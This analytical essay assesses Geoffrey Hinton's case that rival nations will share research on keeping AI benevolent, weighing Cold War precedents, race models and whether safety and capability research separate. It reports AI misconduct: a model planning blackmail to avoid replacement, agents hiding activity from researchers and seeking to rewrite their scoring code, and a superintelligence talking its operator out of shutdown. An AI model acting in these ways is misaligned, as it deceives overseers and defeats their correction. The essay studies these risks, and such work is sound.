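# Geoffrey Hinton's argument that rival nations will share research on keeping AI benevolent

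## What Hinton said in Shanghai and how he came to say it

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. He spent most of his career on artificial neural networks, programs that loosely imitate the brain and learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Nearly all of today's AI consists of such networks. Hinton and John Hopfield of Princeton University shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for their work on neural networks, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T’s Geoffrey Hinton delivers Nobel lecture alongside co-laureate* (2024).

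Since 2023 Hinton has warned of AI takeover, in which AI systems take control of the world from people against their wishes. He is gloomy about most of this subject but hopeful about cooperation between countries. He argues that even rivals such as the United States and China will share methods of preventing a takeover, because no government wants one. He made this case on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he also proposed an international network of institutions to share these methods.

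### Leaving Google, and a guess at the odds

Hinton left Google in 2023, when he was 75. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), he says that he had decided to retire at that age anyway, and that wanting to talk about the dangers of AI was a further reason, though people usually give it as the reason he quit. In TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, an interview from late 2025, he recalls timing his exit so that he could talk to the *New York Times* on 1 May.

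A technical project had changed Hinton's mind a few months earlier. He was trying to work out how analog hardware could run a large language model (the kind of network behind ChatGPT, which learns by predicting text) on 30 watts instead of megawatts. He had believed for fifty years that making computers more like brains would make them better, but during this work he concluded that digital machines have an advantage brains can never have. Many identical copies of one model can each study a different part of the data and then pool what they have learned by exchanging trillions of bits. People have to pass knowledge on in sentences, which is very slow. Hinton now expected AI to overtake people sooner than he had thought.

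He has also estimated the danger. "It's sort of 10% to 20% chance that these things will take over," he said in an April 2025 interview covered by Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. He called it a "wild guess" at the time. Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, attach the same 10 to 20 percent to human extinction within three decades and trace it to a December 2024 speech. An AI could take control and leave people alive, so the two estimates ought to differ unless takeover nearly always ends in extinction. Wood (2026), in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*, reports that Hinton told Australian radio in September 2026 that such estimates rest on instinct and that the honest range runs from well above 1 percent to well below 99.

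Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked the figure that same month as "not grounded on science" and added that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Some were. Hinton admits he said in 2016 that AI would read medical images much better than clinicians by 2021, which was too early. He has also underestimated the pace of progress. Ten years before today's chatbots, he would have said they were thirty years away. In *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), Hinton replied to Huang that he had not been predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. Huang is right that the number has no scientific basis, but Hinton's reply holds for any probability that isn't tiny, and his case for cooperation doesn't depend on a more precise estimate.

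### Why he expects AI to seek control

The reasoning starts from AI agents, systems that don't just answer questions but act in the world, for example by spending money with someone's credit card. An agent is of little use unless it can break a task into sub-goals. In Hinton's example, someone travelling from Britain to North America has the sub-goal of getting to an airport. Some sub-goals help with almost any task. An agent has a reason to keep itself in existence, because otherwise it can't finish the task, and to gain control over its surroundings, because more control lets it get more done. It could therefore seek power without being programmed to want it and without any malice towards people. AI safety researchers call this argument instrumental convergence and were making it long before Hinton took it up.

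*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarises a newer illustration that Hinton gave in September 2026. Someone tells an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A really intelligent one would see that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world, and would drop the idea. Greater intelligence therefore protects against the crudest misreadings, but Hinton doesn't think it protects against much else, because an AI can understand what people meant and still care mainly about completing the task, which is what he thinks current systems care about.

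Hinton often cites an experiment in which researchers let a model read emails revealing an engineer's affair and told it that this engineer was about to replace it with a better model. The model planned to blackmail him. Hinton calls this spontaneous, but that overstates it, since the researchers had supplied both the threat and the means of responding to it. The experiment shows that a model can form such a plan, but not how often one would do so in ordinary use.

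An incident in July 2026 is harder to dismiss as staged. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents, instructed to find a way to exploit a software flaw, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Hinton's account, they worked together and hid what they were doing from the researchers. In 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), a Chinese translation of his interview with the American broadcaster PBS, Hinton describes what appears to be the same incident. The agents were looking for the code that scored their work, so that they could change it and collect the reward without doing the task properly. Nobody had given them that sub-goal. They were trying to get a better score, which is still a long way from trying to gain control over people.

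### Why he rules out an off switch and a halt

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has suggested keeping a switch to turn off a dangerous AI. Hinton objects that the AI could persuade the person in charge of the switch not to use it. He says AI systems are already about as persuasive as people, and superintelligent AI (AI much more intelligent than people at nearly everything) would be far more so. It would explain that without it the electricity would fail and the world would starve, and the person would leave it on. Cutting the AI off from every network would not help if it could still speak to someone. Hinton compares this to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, which in his view Donald Trump brought about by talking, without going there himself.

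He was still making the persuasion argument in November 2026. As it stands, the argument covers one operator who listens to the system. Several operators ordered not to converse with it would presumably be harder to persuade. Hinton makes a second, broader objection in One Decision's podcast *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), released two days before the Shanghai speech. He says that by the time anyone wants to press the button, AI will be allocating work among data centres and may be able to interfere with whatever the button is supposed to trigger.

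Hinton told the same podcast that he saw no chance of governments agreeing not to build such systems. Nuclear weapons are only good for blowing things up, whereas AI will do a great deal of good in healthcare, education and most industries. A ban would also be very hard to police, since no country would give inspectors the access they needed to its servers. And any company or country that stopped would expect its competitors to carry on. He had made that last point in May 2023, citing the rivalries between Google and Microsoft and between the United States and China.

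His position on the speed of AI development has since shifted somewhat. In September 2026 he backed a call from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to slow AI progress, and said it would be foolish to build systems more intelligent than people before anyone knows how to control them. He still expects superintelligent AI, and now thinks it may be only a few years away, rather than the ten or twenty he once assumed.

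Hinton often compares humanity to someone with a pet tiger cub. The owner can train it so that it never wants to kill anyone, or can get rid of it. He thinks getting rid of AI is no longer an option, so people's safety depends on what AI wants once it is powerful. He uses "benevolent AI" to mean AI that could take over or get rid of people but does not want to. "It'll have the ability, it mustn't want to," he told One Decision.

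Most researchers would call this alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims match what people intend or value. Hinton is wary of the word. He told TMTPost that people's values conflict, and that asking an AI to align with all of them is like asking for a line parallel to two lines that meet at right angles. Benevolence in his sense is a narrower goal. It suits a proposal aimed at rival governments, which could agree that AI should not want to get rid of people even if they agreed on little else. He does not always use the term consistently, though. In September 2026 he said that even a very benevolent superintelligent AI would push people aside when its task required it. Such an AI would not be benevolent in the sense he used in Shanghai, which was not wanting to take control at all.

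### The speech

Hinton called the speech "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?", a title he had already used for lectures including the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024) and, less than two months before Shanghai, the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* (2025). Much of the speech concerns language. Hinton describes a tiny language model he built in 1985, which combined the theory that a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words with the theory that it is a large set of features (such as being animate, for "cat"). The model learned features for each word and used them to predict the next word. Today's large models do the same on a much larger scale, adjusting the features of all the words in a sentence until they fit together. Hinton believes that people understand sentences in much the same way, and if they do, machines can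 understand them too.

The lecture then compares digital minds with biological ones. A digital model can run on any suitable machine, so it outlives the hardware, and Hinton (2023) calls it "immortal" in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* This portability requires a lot of energy. What a brain knows is tied to that particular brain and dies with it. Identical copies of a digital model can also pool what they learn, and with these advantages in mind, Hinton leans towards answering yes to the question in his title.

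Unlike his academic talks, Hinton's Shanghai speech was part of an opening ceremony attended by more than 1,200 guests from over thirty countries, where China's premier, Li Qiang, gave a keynote. Hinton had just come from a meeting of AI scientists where he signed a joint statement, the Shanghai Consensus. He ended the speech by addressing governments.

Hinton first conceded that countries will not cooperate on cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons or fake videos that manipulate public opinion, because each may want to use AI against the others in those areas. He said that preventing AI takeover is different, and compared it to American and Soviet cooperation on avoiding nuclear war during the Cold War. He proposed a network of institutions to study how to train a highly intelligent AI that does not want to get rid of people. Each country would do its own research and share the results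 with the others. Several countries already have roughly similar bodies, national safety institutes that study or test the safety of advanced AI.

The scheme depends on a technical assumption, which Hinton worded cautiously. He said the techniques for training a benevolent AI "may be moderately independent" of the techniques for making AI smarter, according to China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025). By the end of the year he was less cautious, telling TMTPost that the two problems were "more or less independent".

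Summaries of his forecast tend to omit the exception he made for the United States. He told reporters after the speech that cooperation should be fairly easy for rational countries but might be "difficult" for the United States under its current administration. This remark comes from RT's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late*, and RT is a Russian state outlet with a strong motive to print it. But he said the same to TMTPost at greater length. He expected no American collaboration while Trump was in power, and thought that some European countries, Singapore, South Korea and China could begin without the United States, which might join later.

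### The argument step by step

Put in order, Hinton's case runs as follows.

1. No government wants AI to take control from people.
2. Governments cooperate where their interests coincide and compete where their interests clash.
3. A takeover that began in one country would be bad for every country, so a government that found a way of preventing takeover would want its rivals to use it as well.
4. Giving up AI is not going to happen and an off switch will not work, so prevention means making superintelligent AI benevolent.
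5. The problem of making AI benevolent is largely separate from the problem of making it smarter.
6. A government can therefore reveal how it makes AI benevolent without giving away its lead in capabilities, that is, in what its AI systems are able to do.
7. So countries, including rivals, will share what works.

Steps 1 to 3 make up the shared-interest claim, and step 5 is the independence claim. Together they imply that governments have a motive to share their methods and can do so without giving up a lead in AI capability. If the independence claim is false, and the methods that make AI benevolent also make it more capable, a government that sincerely fears AI takeover would have to weigh that fear against the loss of its lead, and it might well keep its methods secret. If a government does not take the danger seriously, being able to share without losing its lead gives it no reason to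 fund the research.

The shared-interest claim is the older of the two. Hinton made it in May 2023, at a conference two days after the *New York Times* published its interview with him. "We're all in the same boat with respect to the existential threat," he said, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, and so "we all ought to be able to cooperate on trying to stop it." He also said he had no simple solution, and named competition between the United States and China as a reason AI development would continue. In 2024 he applied the claim to Beijing, arguing that the Chinese Communist Party does not want to lose power to AI. This version of the claim does not depend on goodwill, because a ruling party that guards its position against everyone else has the same reason to guard it against a machine.

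At the Shanghai conference, Hinton told Jin and Qian of the Chinese financial news service Yicai that "people cooperate when interests are aligned." He said that all countries want to prevent an AI takeover, and that a country that discovered a good way of doing so "would be very happy to share it". Two years earlier, he had said that countries ought to be able to cooperate. He inferred their willingness to share from what governments have to lose, and cited no case of a government that had given such a method to a rival.

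## Do rival governments share an interest in preventing AI takeover?

In Shanghai, Hinton said that countries' interests align on preventing AI takeover but clash on cyberattacks, fake videos and lethal autonomous weapons. He later told TMTPost that governments will also cooperate to stop people from using AI to create new viruses.

The sorting makes sense if the test is whether a government can aim the danger at somebody else. It can aim a cyberattack at a rival without being harmed itself, but it can't do that with an AI that seizes control from everyone. Viruses are a harder case than Hinton allows, because a virus can spread back to the country that made it and governments have worked on them as weapons anyway. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a study of international technology races, notes that pathogens escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories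 several times. Soviet leaders presumably thought they could contain the pathogens and use them only against others. A government could make the same mistake about a powerful AI and see it as its own weapon rather than as the common threat Hinton describes.

Governments may also come to cooperate on issues where they now compete. Hinton told One Decision he hopes that countries will eventually restrict autonomous weapons, though only after armies have used them and people have seen the results, as happened with chemical weapons in the First World War. Constantin reported that in October 2026 he joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. Hinton counts cyberattacks among the issues on which governments compete, but even governments that want their own AI hackers may share an interest in keeping all such systems under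 human control.

### The Cold War comparison

On the podcast, as in Shanghai, Hinton drew a parallel with American and Soviet cooperation on avoiding nuclear war. The parallel appealed to one of his hosts, Sir Richard Dearlove, a former head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. It reminded Dearlove of the strategic arms limitation talks, and he thought it pointed towards a worldwide disarmament treaty.

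Hinton rejected such a treaty, as he did a ban, because AI is useful and inspection is difficult. Dearlove later said that the treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear proliferation had had some success, and asked whether benevolent AI shouldn't come with an international control regime for military uses. Hinton replied that about ten years earlier, he and others had written to the British defence ministry asking it to regulate autonomous weapons. He said the ministry had answered that such weapons were too far off to worry about, and that they could be very useful, so perhaps Britain did not want to regulate them.

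Hinton relies on the Cold War as a precedent while rejecting its best-known form of cooperation. He needs a case in which one side gave the other a way to make its weapons safer, and permissive action links provide one. These are mechanisms that prevent anyone from launching or detonating a nuclear warhead without a secret code. American officials told the Soviet Union about them in the early 1960s because they reasoned that an unauthorised Soviet launch would endanger Americans too. This is very close to what Hinton predicts for AI, since the two countries were bitter rivals and the Americans shared the information without needing a treaty.

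The United States was less willing to share later. In the 1990s the Clinton administration turned down a Chinese request for help with the same technology because it feared revealing too much about the design of American warheads. After 2001 Washington paid for equipment and training to guard Pakistan's arsenal but did not share the links. The American interest in preventing an unauthorised launch was much the same each time, so a shared interest was not enough to make Washington share. The general idea of a coded lock revealed little, but the engineering that builds one into a warhead could reveal a lot. Hinton's independence claim in effect assumes that methods for benevolent AI will be more like the idea than the engineering in how much they reveal.

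Hinton's other precedent is weaker. The United States and Russia kept running a space station together despite bad relations, which shows that a technical project can survive political hostility, but neither country was helping the other guard against a common danger.

### Why sharing needs less trust than a treaty

Under a disarmament treaty, each country gives up weapons in return for a promise that the others will do the same. A country that keeps its promise while a rival cheats is worse off than if it had never signed, which is why such treaties usually need inspections. A government that shares a safety method gives up much less, because it can keep using the method at home and loses only the effort of explaining it if the rival ignores it. This assumes that the method reveals nothing about how to make AI smarter.

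The recipient also wouldn't have to rely much on the sender's word. Each institute in Hinton's proposed network would test techniques on its own country's smartest AI, so one in Beijing could repeat an American test on a Chinese model. Hinton hopes such a technique could give an AI something like a maternal instinct, so that it would care about people as a mother cares about her baby. If researchers in either country worked out how to do this, it might lead to genuine international cooperation, according to a summary of his views by GZERO Media (2025).

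Some trust is still necessary. A technique may pass every test on today's models and fail on a more capable one, and the recipient would not know whether the supplying country had found the flaw and kept quiet. The supplier has to guess what its rival will do with a safer system.

A government could also ask for something in return for sharing research. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The pact is sometimes self-enforcing, because each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. In Hinton's version, the government that shares asks for nothing back, because he thinks having a safer rival is enough of a reward.

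### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows why rival governments might share an interest in preventing AI takeover. Suppose two states are each building very powerful AI, and each runs an independent 10 percent risk of a takeover that would be a disaster for both. The chance of avoiding a takeover is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, which leaves a total risk of 19 percent. Now suppose one state discovers a method that halves the risk for whoever uses it.

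| | Discoverer's risk | Rival's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state has the method | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| The discoverer keeps it | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| The discoverer shares it | 5% | 5% | 9.75% |
| It shares, and the rival builds a system with twice the underlying risk | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| It shares, and the rival builds a system with three times the underlying risk | 5% | 15% | 19.25% |

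Sharing cuts the danger to the discoverer's own people by almost five percentage points. This is the most persuasive form of the shared-interest claim, because it gives the discoverer a reason to share even if it dislikes its rival and expects nothing back, not even research.

The last two rows show how the benefit can disappear. The rival may use the method to justify building a system it had considered too dangerous. If the new system has twice the underlying risk, the discoverer gains nothing by sharing the method. If it has three times the risk, both states are slightly worse off than before the discovery. A method that halves risk is worth sharing only if the recipient less than doubles the underlying risk it takes on.

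### When safer technology leads to more danger

Stafford and colleagues found a similar effect in a formal model. Two states race to be first to use a technology that would give the winner a decisive military or political advantage. Each state's technical knowledge grows over time, partly by chance, and in each period the state chooses whether to deploy what it has or wait. A state that deploys a more capable version has a better chance of winning, but it also runs a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt its rival as well as itself. A state with more knowledge can deploy the same version more safely, and at the highest level of knowledge the risk is gone.

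The model scores how bad each outcome is for a state. A disaster scores 1, winning scores 0, and losing scores somewhere in between, at a value called enmity. Each state would therefore rather lose than suffer a disaster, which is what Hinton assumes about AI takeover. Stafford and colleagues describe disasters such as an accidental nuclear war, but the model requires only that a disaster harm both sides.

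If the most powerful version is made safer, each use is less likely to end in disaster, but states that had been holding it back may decide to use it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* calls this second effect risk compensation, and it can outweigh the first. In one computation, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the chance of disaster per use is below about 17 percent, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage. Slightly above 17 percent, the state that is behind can wait, and above about 20 percent the leader can too. Lowering the chance from just over 17 percent to just under it therefore makes an eventual disaster more likely.

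Shared safety knowledge is most likely to backfire when states are still holding back their riskiest systems and the improvement is small. Once they are deploying everything they have, any further improvement in safety lowers the risk. Very hostile states reach that point sooner because they are willing to deploy dangerous systems anyway. More hostility never lowers the overall risk in the model, but rivals as wary of each other as the United States and China may already be holding back less, which leaves less room for a new safety method to make them less cautious.

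Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the work can substantially reduce the danger. A proven way of making AI benevolent would easily meet that standard, but the early results from Hinton's network probably would not. Hinton told TMTPost that keeping material such as the diaries of serial killers out of an AI's training data would make it less dangerous but would not solve the whole problem. A government that adopted a dozen such partial measures might feel safe enough to build an AI that was still too dangerous.

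### Governments that don't believe in the danger

All of this assumes that governments take the risk seriously. In the worked example, sharing is worth 4.75 percentage points to a government that accepts the numbers. A government that sees only a one in ten chance that the danger is real would value the same gain at less than half a point, and a small worry about losing its lead could outweigh that.

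Nvidia chief Jensen Huang would see no value in preventing an AI takeover, since he says "there is a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). In the interview where he attacked Hinton's estimate, he called such predictions "hurtful", arguing that they could scare young people away from college. He does support some precautions. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he backed outside auditors and said that labs unable to control their models should not release them. But he is treating loss of control as a defect for the manufacturer to fix, which governments don't need to discuss with their rivals.

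Huang's view matters here mainly because, as Scribner (2026) observes in *Enough predictions*, it matches that of President Trump, who promotes faster AI development as a way to compete with China. Hinton had two replies to Huang besides his comparison with a bus that might crash. The first was that "if it takes over, you don't get a second chance." That is a good argument for caution if the probability of takeover is low, but it won't persuade someone who puts it at zero. The second, which officials can at least check for themselves, was that rogue AI agents had now talked to one another, something people had dismissed as science fiction a few years earlier.

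Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, holds a more moderate view that is harder to answer. Margaret Hoover, who interviewed Hinton for PBS in the conversation that 观察者网 translated, told him that Li agrees AI poses urgent risks but thinks people exaggerate the threat of extinction, and that she considers such talk a distraction and a poor basis for policy. Hinton replied that one camp consists of experts who gave up jobs at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to warn the public, while the other says there is nothing to worry about and asks not to be regulated. He asked which camp has a vested interest, and pointed out that the people who own the AI companies also advise the government.

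It is fair to question Huang's motives, since his company sells the chips, but the question fits Li much less well. She co-founded an AI company, but by Hoover's account she disagreed about which risks should shape policy and never said there was no risk. Huang has also accused AI leaders who talk about doomsday of having ulterior motives. A government persuaded by Li could cooperate with China on many other AI problems and still rank takeover near the bottom of its priorities.

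Hinton knows that the weak point in his argument is whether governments believe the threat. He told PBS that politicians have not really grasped the threat of takeover, and told One Decision that they "will just blow with the wind". At present the pressure on them comes from the big technology companies, and he wants the public to push the other way, as with climate change. Climate change also shows how slowly governments can act even when every country stands to lose, although cutting emissions costs far more than sharing a research result.

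Hinton is more optimistic about Beijing. He told TMTPost that many of China's leaders are engineers and so are more likely to understand what AI is and why it might take over. This seems a weak reason, since Huang also trained as an engineer.

### Governments that accept the danger

A government might also fully believe Hinton's warning and go ahead anyway, because it fears its rival more. Stafford and colleagues open their paper with an example from 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere or the hydrogen in the oceans and destroy all complex life. His calculations were flawed, but some worry remained when the United States went ahead with the first test in July 1945. It had built the bomb partly for fear that Nazi Germany was building one, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

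During the Cold War, President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons without his approval if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew this made it easier for a subordinate to start a nuclear war by mistake. He wanted to prevent an accidental war, but he also wanted to be sure of stopping an invasion.

The model's payoffs show how such a choice can be rational. Suppose, again with invented odds, that a state is certain to lose the race if it waits. If it deploys now, it runs a 20 percent risk of disaster and otherwise has an even chance of winning. On a scale of harm where winning is 0 and disaster is 1, if losing is 0.6, the expected harm is 0.6 from waiting and 0.44 from deploying, so the state deploys. If losing is 0.3, the expected harm is 0.3 from waiting and 0.32 from deploying, so it waits. The two cases differ only in how much the state minds losing, since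 disaster is equally bad in both and worse than losing.

In the model, a state is most tempted to cut corners when it has fallen behind but would still have a reasonable chance of winning by doing so. If the rivals are very hostile, the danger can fall when that state catches up, because it can then compete less recklessly. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that races also tend to be more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Many people in Washington and the AI companies think a small lead would matter that much in a race to superintelligent AI.

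Rival governments still have a motive to share. A reckless rival endangers everyone, so each side gains something if the other has a method that makes its AI systems safer. But the method may also let the rival deploy systems it would otherwise have had to hold back, and so improve its chance of winning. In the worked example, sharing lowers the risk of disaster by 4.75 percentage points. If the discoverer considers losing 0.3 times as bad as disaster, sharing is worthwhile unless it raises the discoverer's own chance of losing by about 16 points. If losing is 0.6 times as bad, the limit is about 8 points. Safety research by hostile rivals is the most likely to reduce the total danger, but these rivals also have the most reason to keep it to themselves.

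## Can research on benevolence be shared without sharing capabilities?

The worked example assumed that a government can give away a method for preventing takeover and keep to itself everything else it knows about building AI. Hinton designed his network of institutes to allow this. On 9 July 2025, in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he called for international institutes to study benevolent AI, but that December he gave TMTPost his fullest description of how they would work.

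Each institute would work on its own country's smartest AI and tell the others which techniques succeeded, without revealing how that AI works. Hinton doesn't expect countries or companies to collaborate on making AI smarter, because each wants to have the smartest one.

### From one country's laboratory to another's

Private companies own the smartest AI in the United States, so an American institute would depend on their cooperation. Testing a training method means training the model, which requires more access than a chatbot user has. The institute would need either the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a neural network responds) or a company willing to do the training for it. Hinton doesn't specify which. A company might offer last year's model to protect its best one, and a method that works on the older model could fail on the newer one. The institute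 would also attract spies, because its staff would know things about the model that foreigners aren't supposed to learn.

Keeping foreigners away from the model is still a strength of the design. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that joint testing may give a partner privileged access to models and testing systems, which the partner could compromise. Hinton's institutes would run their experiments separately and exchange only the results.

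Next, the institute has to find out whether a technique worked. An AI with no wish to take over and an AI that hides the wish would answer most questions the same way. Researchers have some help for now because today's systems do much of their thinking in English. Hinton told PBS, in the interview 观察者网 translated, that scientists can read these thoughts and sometimes find plans to deceive people. He expects AI systems to develop their own languages, and people will then be unable to read their thoughts. The decisive test would be to put an AI in a position to take over and see what it did, but nobody could responsibly run that test, so the institutes would have to rely on evidence from weaker systems in safer settings.

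The institute could then send abroad anything from a sentence of advice to a complete recipe. Advice to keep certain material out of the training data reveals almost nothing about the model. A rival could much more easily reproduce a recipe that lists the exact data, the order of training and the scores at each stage, but would also learn a good deal from it about how the sender builds its AI.

A technique for keeping one model benevolent may not work on another, even if it is shared in full. Hinton told One Decision that a small network can learn to mimic a big network's predictions, and so acquire much of its knowledge, even though the two work quite differently inside. A technique that adjusts an internal feature of an American model might not work on a Chinese one that lacks the feature. Techniques that work through the training data should transfer more easily.

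This kind of mimicry, called distillation, is also a way for capabilities to leak. Hinton thinks the Chinese company DeepSeek probably trained its models on the outputs of larger ones. Suppose an American technique were a million examples of kind and honest behaviour, all written by America's best model. If a Chinese institute trained its own model on them, that model might pick up some of the American model's general abilities as well as its kindness. The Americans could avoid this by having people or a weaker model write the examples, though the examples might then be worse.

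If the technique fails in Beijing, the institute there can't easily tell why. Perhaps it doesn't suit Chinese models, or the Americans left something out, or it never worked. Inspecting the American model would help, but Hinton doesn't expect any country to allow that. Bucknall and colleagues describe research that might avoid this problem by finding ways to confirm a particular claim without revealing other information. One such method would confirm whether a developer had trained a model on a given set of data. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Much of the technology is still immature.

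The recipient also has to worry about sabotage. When rivals build something together, either can hide a backdoor in it, a weakness to exploit later. A large file of training data would be a good place to hide one. A cautious institute would ask for a description of the data and assemble its own.

Finally, Hinton's proposal doesn't require anyone to use the techniques that are shared. He concedes that selecting training data more strictly would leave less data to train on. A company trying to build the smartest AI might agree with the institute's findings but decide that following them would put it at too great a disadvantage.

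### What the institutes would study

The design includes little detail about the techniques. One of Hinton's two suggestions is to choose training data more carefully. Because a neural network gets its knowledge from data, Hinton compares developers' control over it to a parent's control over a child. He told One Decision that rewards and punishments help, but that setting a good example matters most. He would keep serial killers' diaries from a child until the child had a strong moral sense, which suggests that the order of the training data might matter as well as its content.

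The other suggestion came less than three weeks after the Shanghai speech. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should build "maternal instincts" into AI. He had looked for cases in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, and found only a baby controlling its mother. He told TMTPost that a great deal of evolution went into this arrangement. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for looking after it, and she genuinely cares about it.

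Hinton likes this model partly because it might work even for a superintelligent AI that could rewrite its own code to stop caring about people. Most mothers would refuse an offer to switch off their maternal instincts because the baby would suffer, and Hinton expects a caring AI to refuse such a change for the same reason. Such an AI would also have no reason to look for a way around any restrictions people had placed on it.

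Hinton doesn't claim to know how to build a benevolent AI. "We don't know how to do that," he told One Decision, and he said in Las Vegas that the technical method wasn't clear to him. In December 2025 he told TMTPost that he had held the maternal view for only a few months and hadn't read all the literature on it. In November 2026 he still thought building such an AI was possible. He complained to PBS that hardly anyone was studying it and that current training makes AI very smart and extremely fixated on reward.

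The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal instincts in humans are bound up with chemistry and physiology, TechCentral.ie reports. His objection weakens the example of motherhood, which shows that evolution could produce such an instinct in animals with hormones but gives engineers very little to copy in a machine without them. The objection doesn't show that a machine can't care about people, and Hinton, who believes AI can already have emotions in a cognitive sense, would deny that caring requires a body.

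A participant in the online discussion *Should we align AI with maternal instinct* worries that developers are a very long way from being able to make an AI act like a devoted mother rather than a possessive one who uses her child for her own gratification, since the two are not so different. This seems the more serious problem for the network, because one institute's small mistake could spread to every country that adopted its method.

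### Is "benevolent" a neutral word?

Hinton is wary of alignment because people's values conflict. His example is the Middle East, where some people believe it is justified to bomb an urban area to kill one terrorist and others call that a war crime. An AI can't agree with both. Rival governments would never share a training method if they had to settle such questions first.

The narrower goal of building an AI that doesn't want to take over avoids such questions, but a mother's care involves more than that. A mother acts on her views about what is good for her child, sometimes against the child's wishes. An AI that cared about people in this way would need some view of what is good for them, which would bring back the disagreements over values that Hinton hoped to avoid.

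Hinton told TMTPost that AI makes it very easy for governments, including those of the United States and China, to suppress dissent. An AI that cared about citizens as a mother cares about her children might refuse to help. No government that uses AI for surveillance would want to import a technique that made its AI refuse.

The maternal model is also hard to reconcile with the shared-interest claim. Governments are supposed to cooperate because none of them wants to lose control to AI. But Hinton told PBS that he doesn't expect people to remain in charge of systems much smarter than they are, and in his model the people are the babies. He admits that the heads of the big technology companies won't like this, and presidents and party leaders would probably like it even less. Fei-Fei Li told Egan that the model was the wrong way to frame the problem, and that nobody should be asked to give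 up human dignity or agency. Hinton could answer that a baby controls its mother in the ways that matter to the baby, but few governments would accept so little control.

The language around the speech blurs the difference between making AI benevolent and making it controllable. Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* describes the aim of Hinton's network as AI that is "benevolent and controllable". A government can support that aim while caring only about control. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a contributor notes that Xi Jinping has spoken publicly about "loss of control" of AI, but finds it unclear whether China's leaders are worried about alignment as AI safety researchers understand it.

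Governments may not need to agree on an AI's goals to share a technique for instilling them. A reliable way of giving an AI a lasting concern for people could presumably also give it a lasting concern for something else, such as the survival of a ruling party. Each country could then use the technique with its own goals, which makes sharing easier to negotiate. But a government that shares the technique might also give its rival a better way to build obedient AI, including AI for the purposes on which Hinton says countries will never cooperate.

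### How separate is safety research from capabilities research?

Bucknall and colleagues examined when rivals can cooperate on AI safety without harming themselves. They judged four areas of research against four risks. The research might make the world's most advanced AI more capable, or help a rival catch up. It might also expose other national secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid or computer networks, or let a partner do deliberate harm, for instance by planting a backdoor.

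| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (confirming claims about AI) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols (agreed procedures and standards) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
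| Evaluations (tests of what AI can and will do) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are easier for rivals to cooperate on than shared computers and evaluations, though they don't advise against cooperating on the latter two. Protocols are the easiest because they consist mostly of what everyone already knows. Shared computers can run safety experiments, but a partner could also use them to build something dangerous. Evaluations carry a less obvious risk, because testers look for ways to draw out a model's full ability, and developers can use the same methods to improve their models. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised its performance on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products.

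These ratings are informed judgments, not measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues don't weigh them against the benefits of cooperation. They also don't rate research on training an AI to have different aims, which is what Hinton proposes. By their criteria, it would probably pose more of the first two risks than evaluations do, since it changes the model rather than just testing it. It would probably expose fewer other secrets, because studying whether an AI seeks control doesn't require knowledge of a power grid. The opportunity for harm would depend on whether the institutes exchanged written descriptions or actual data and code.

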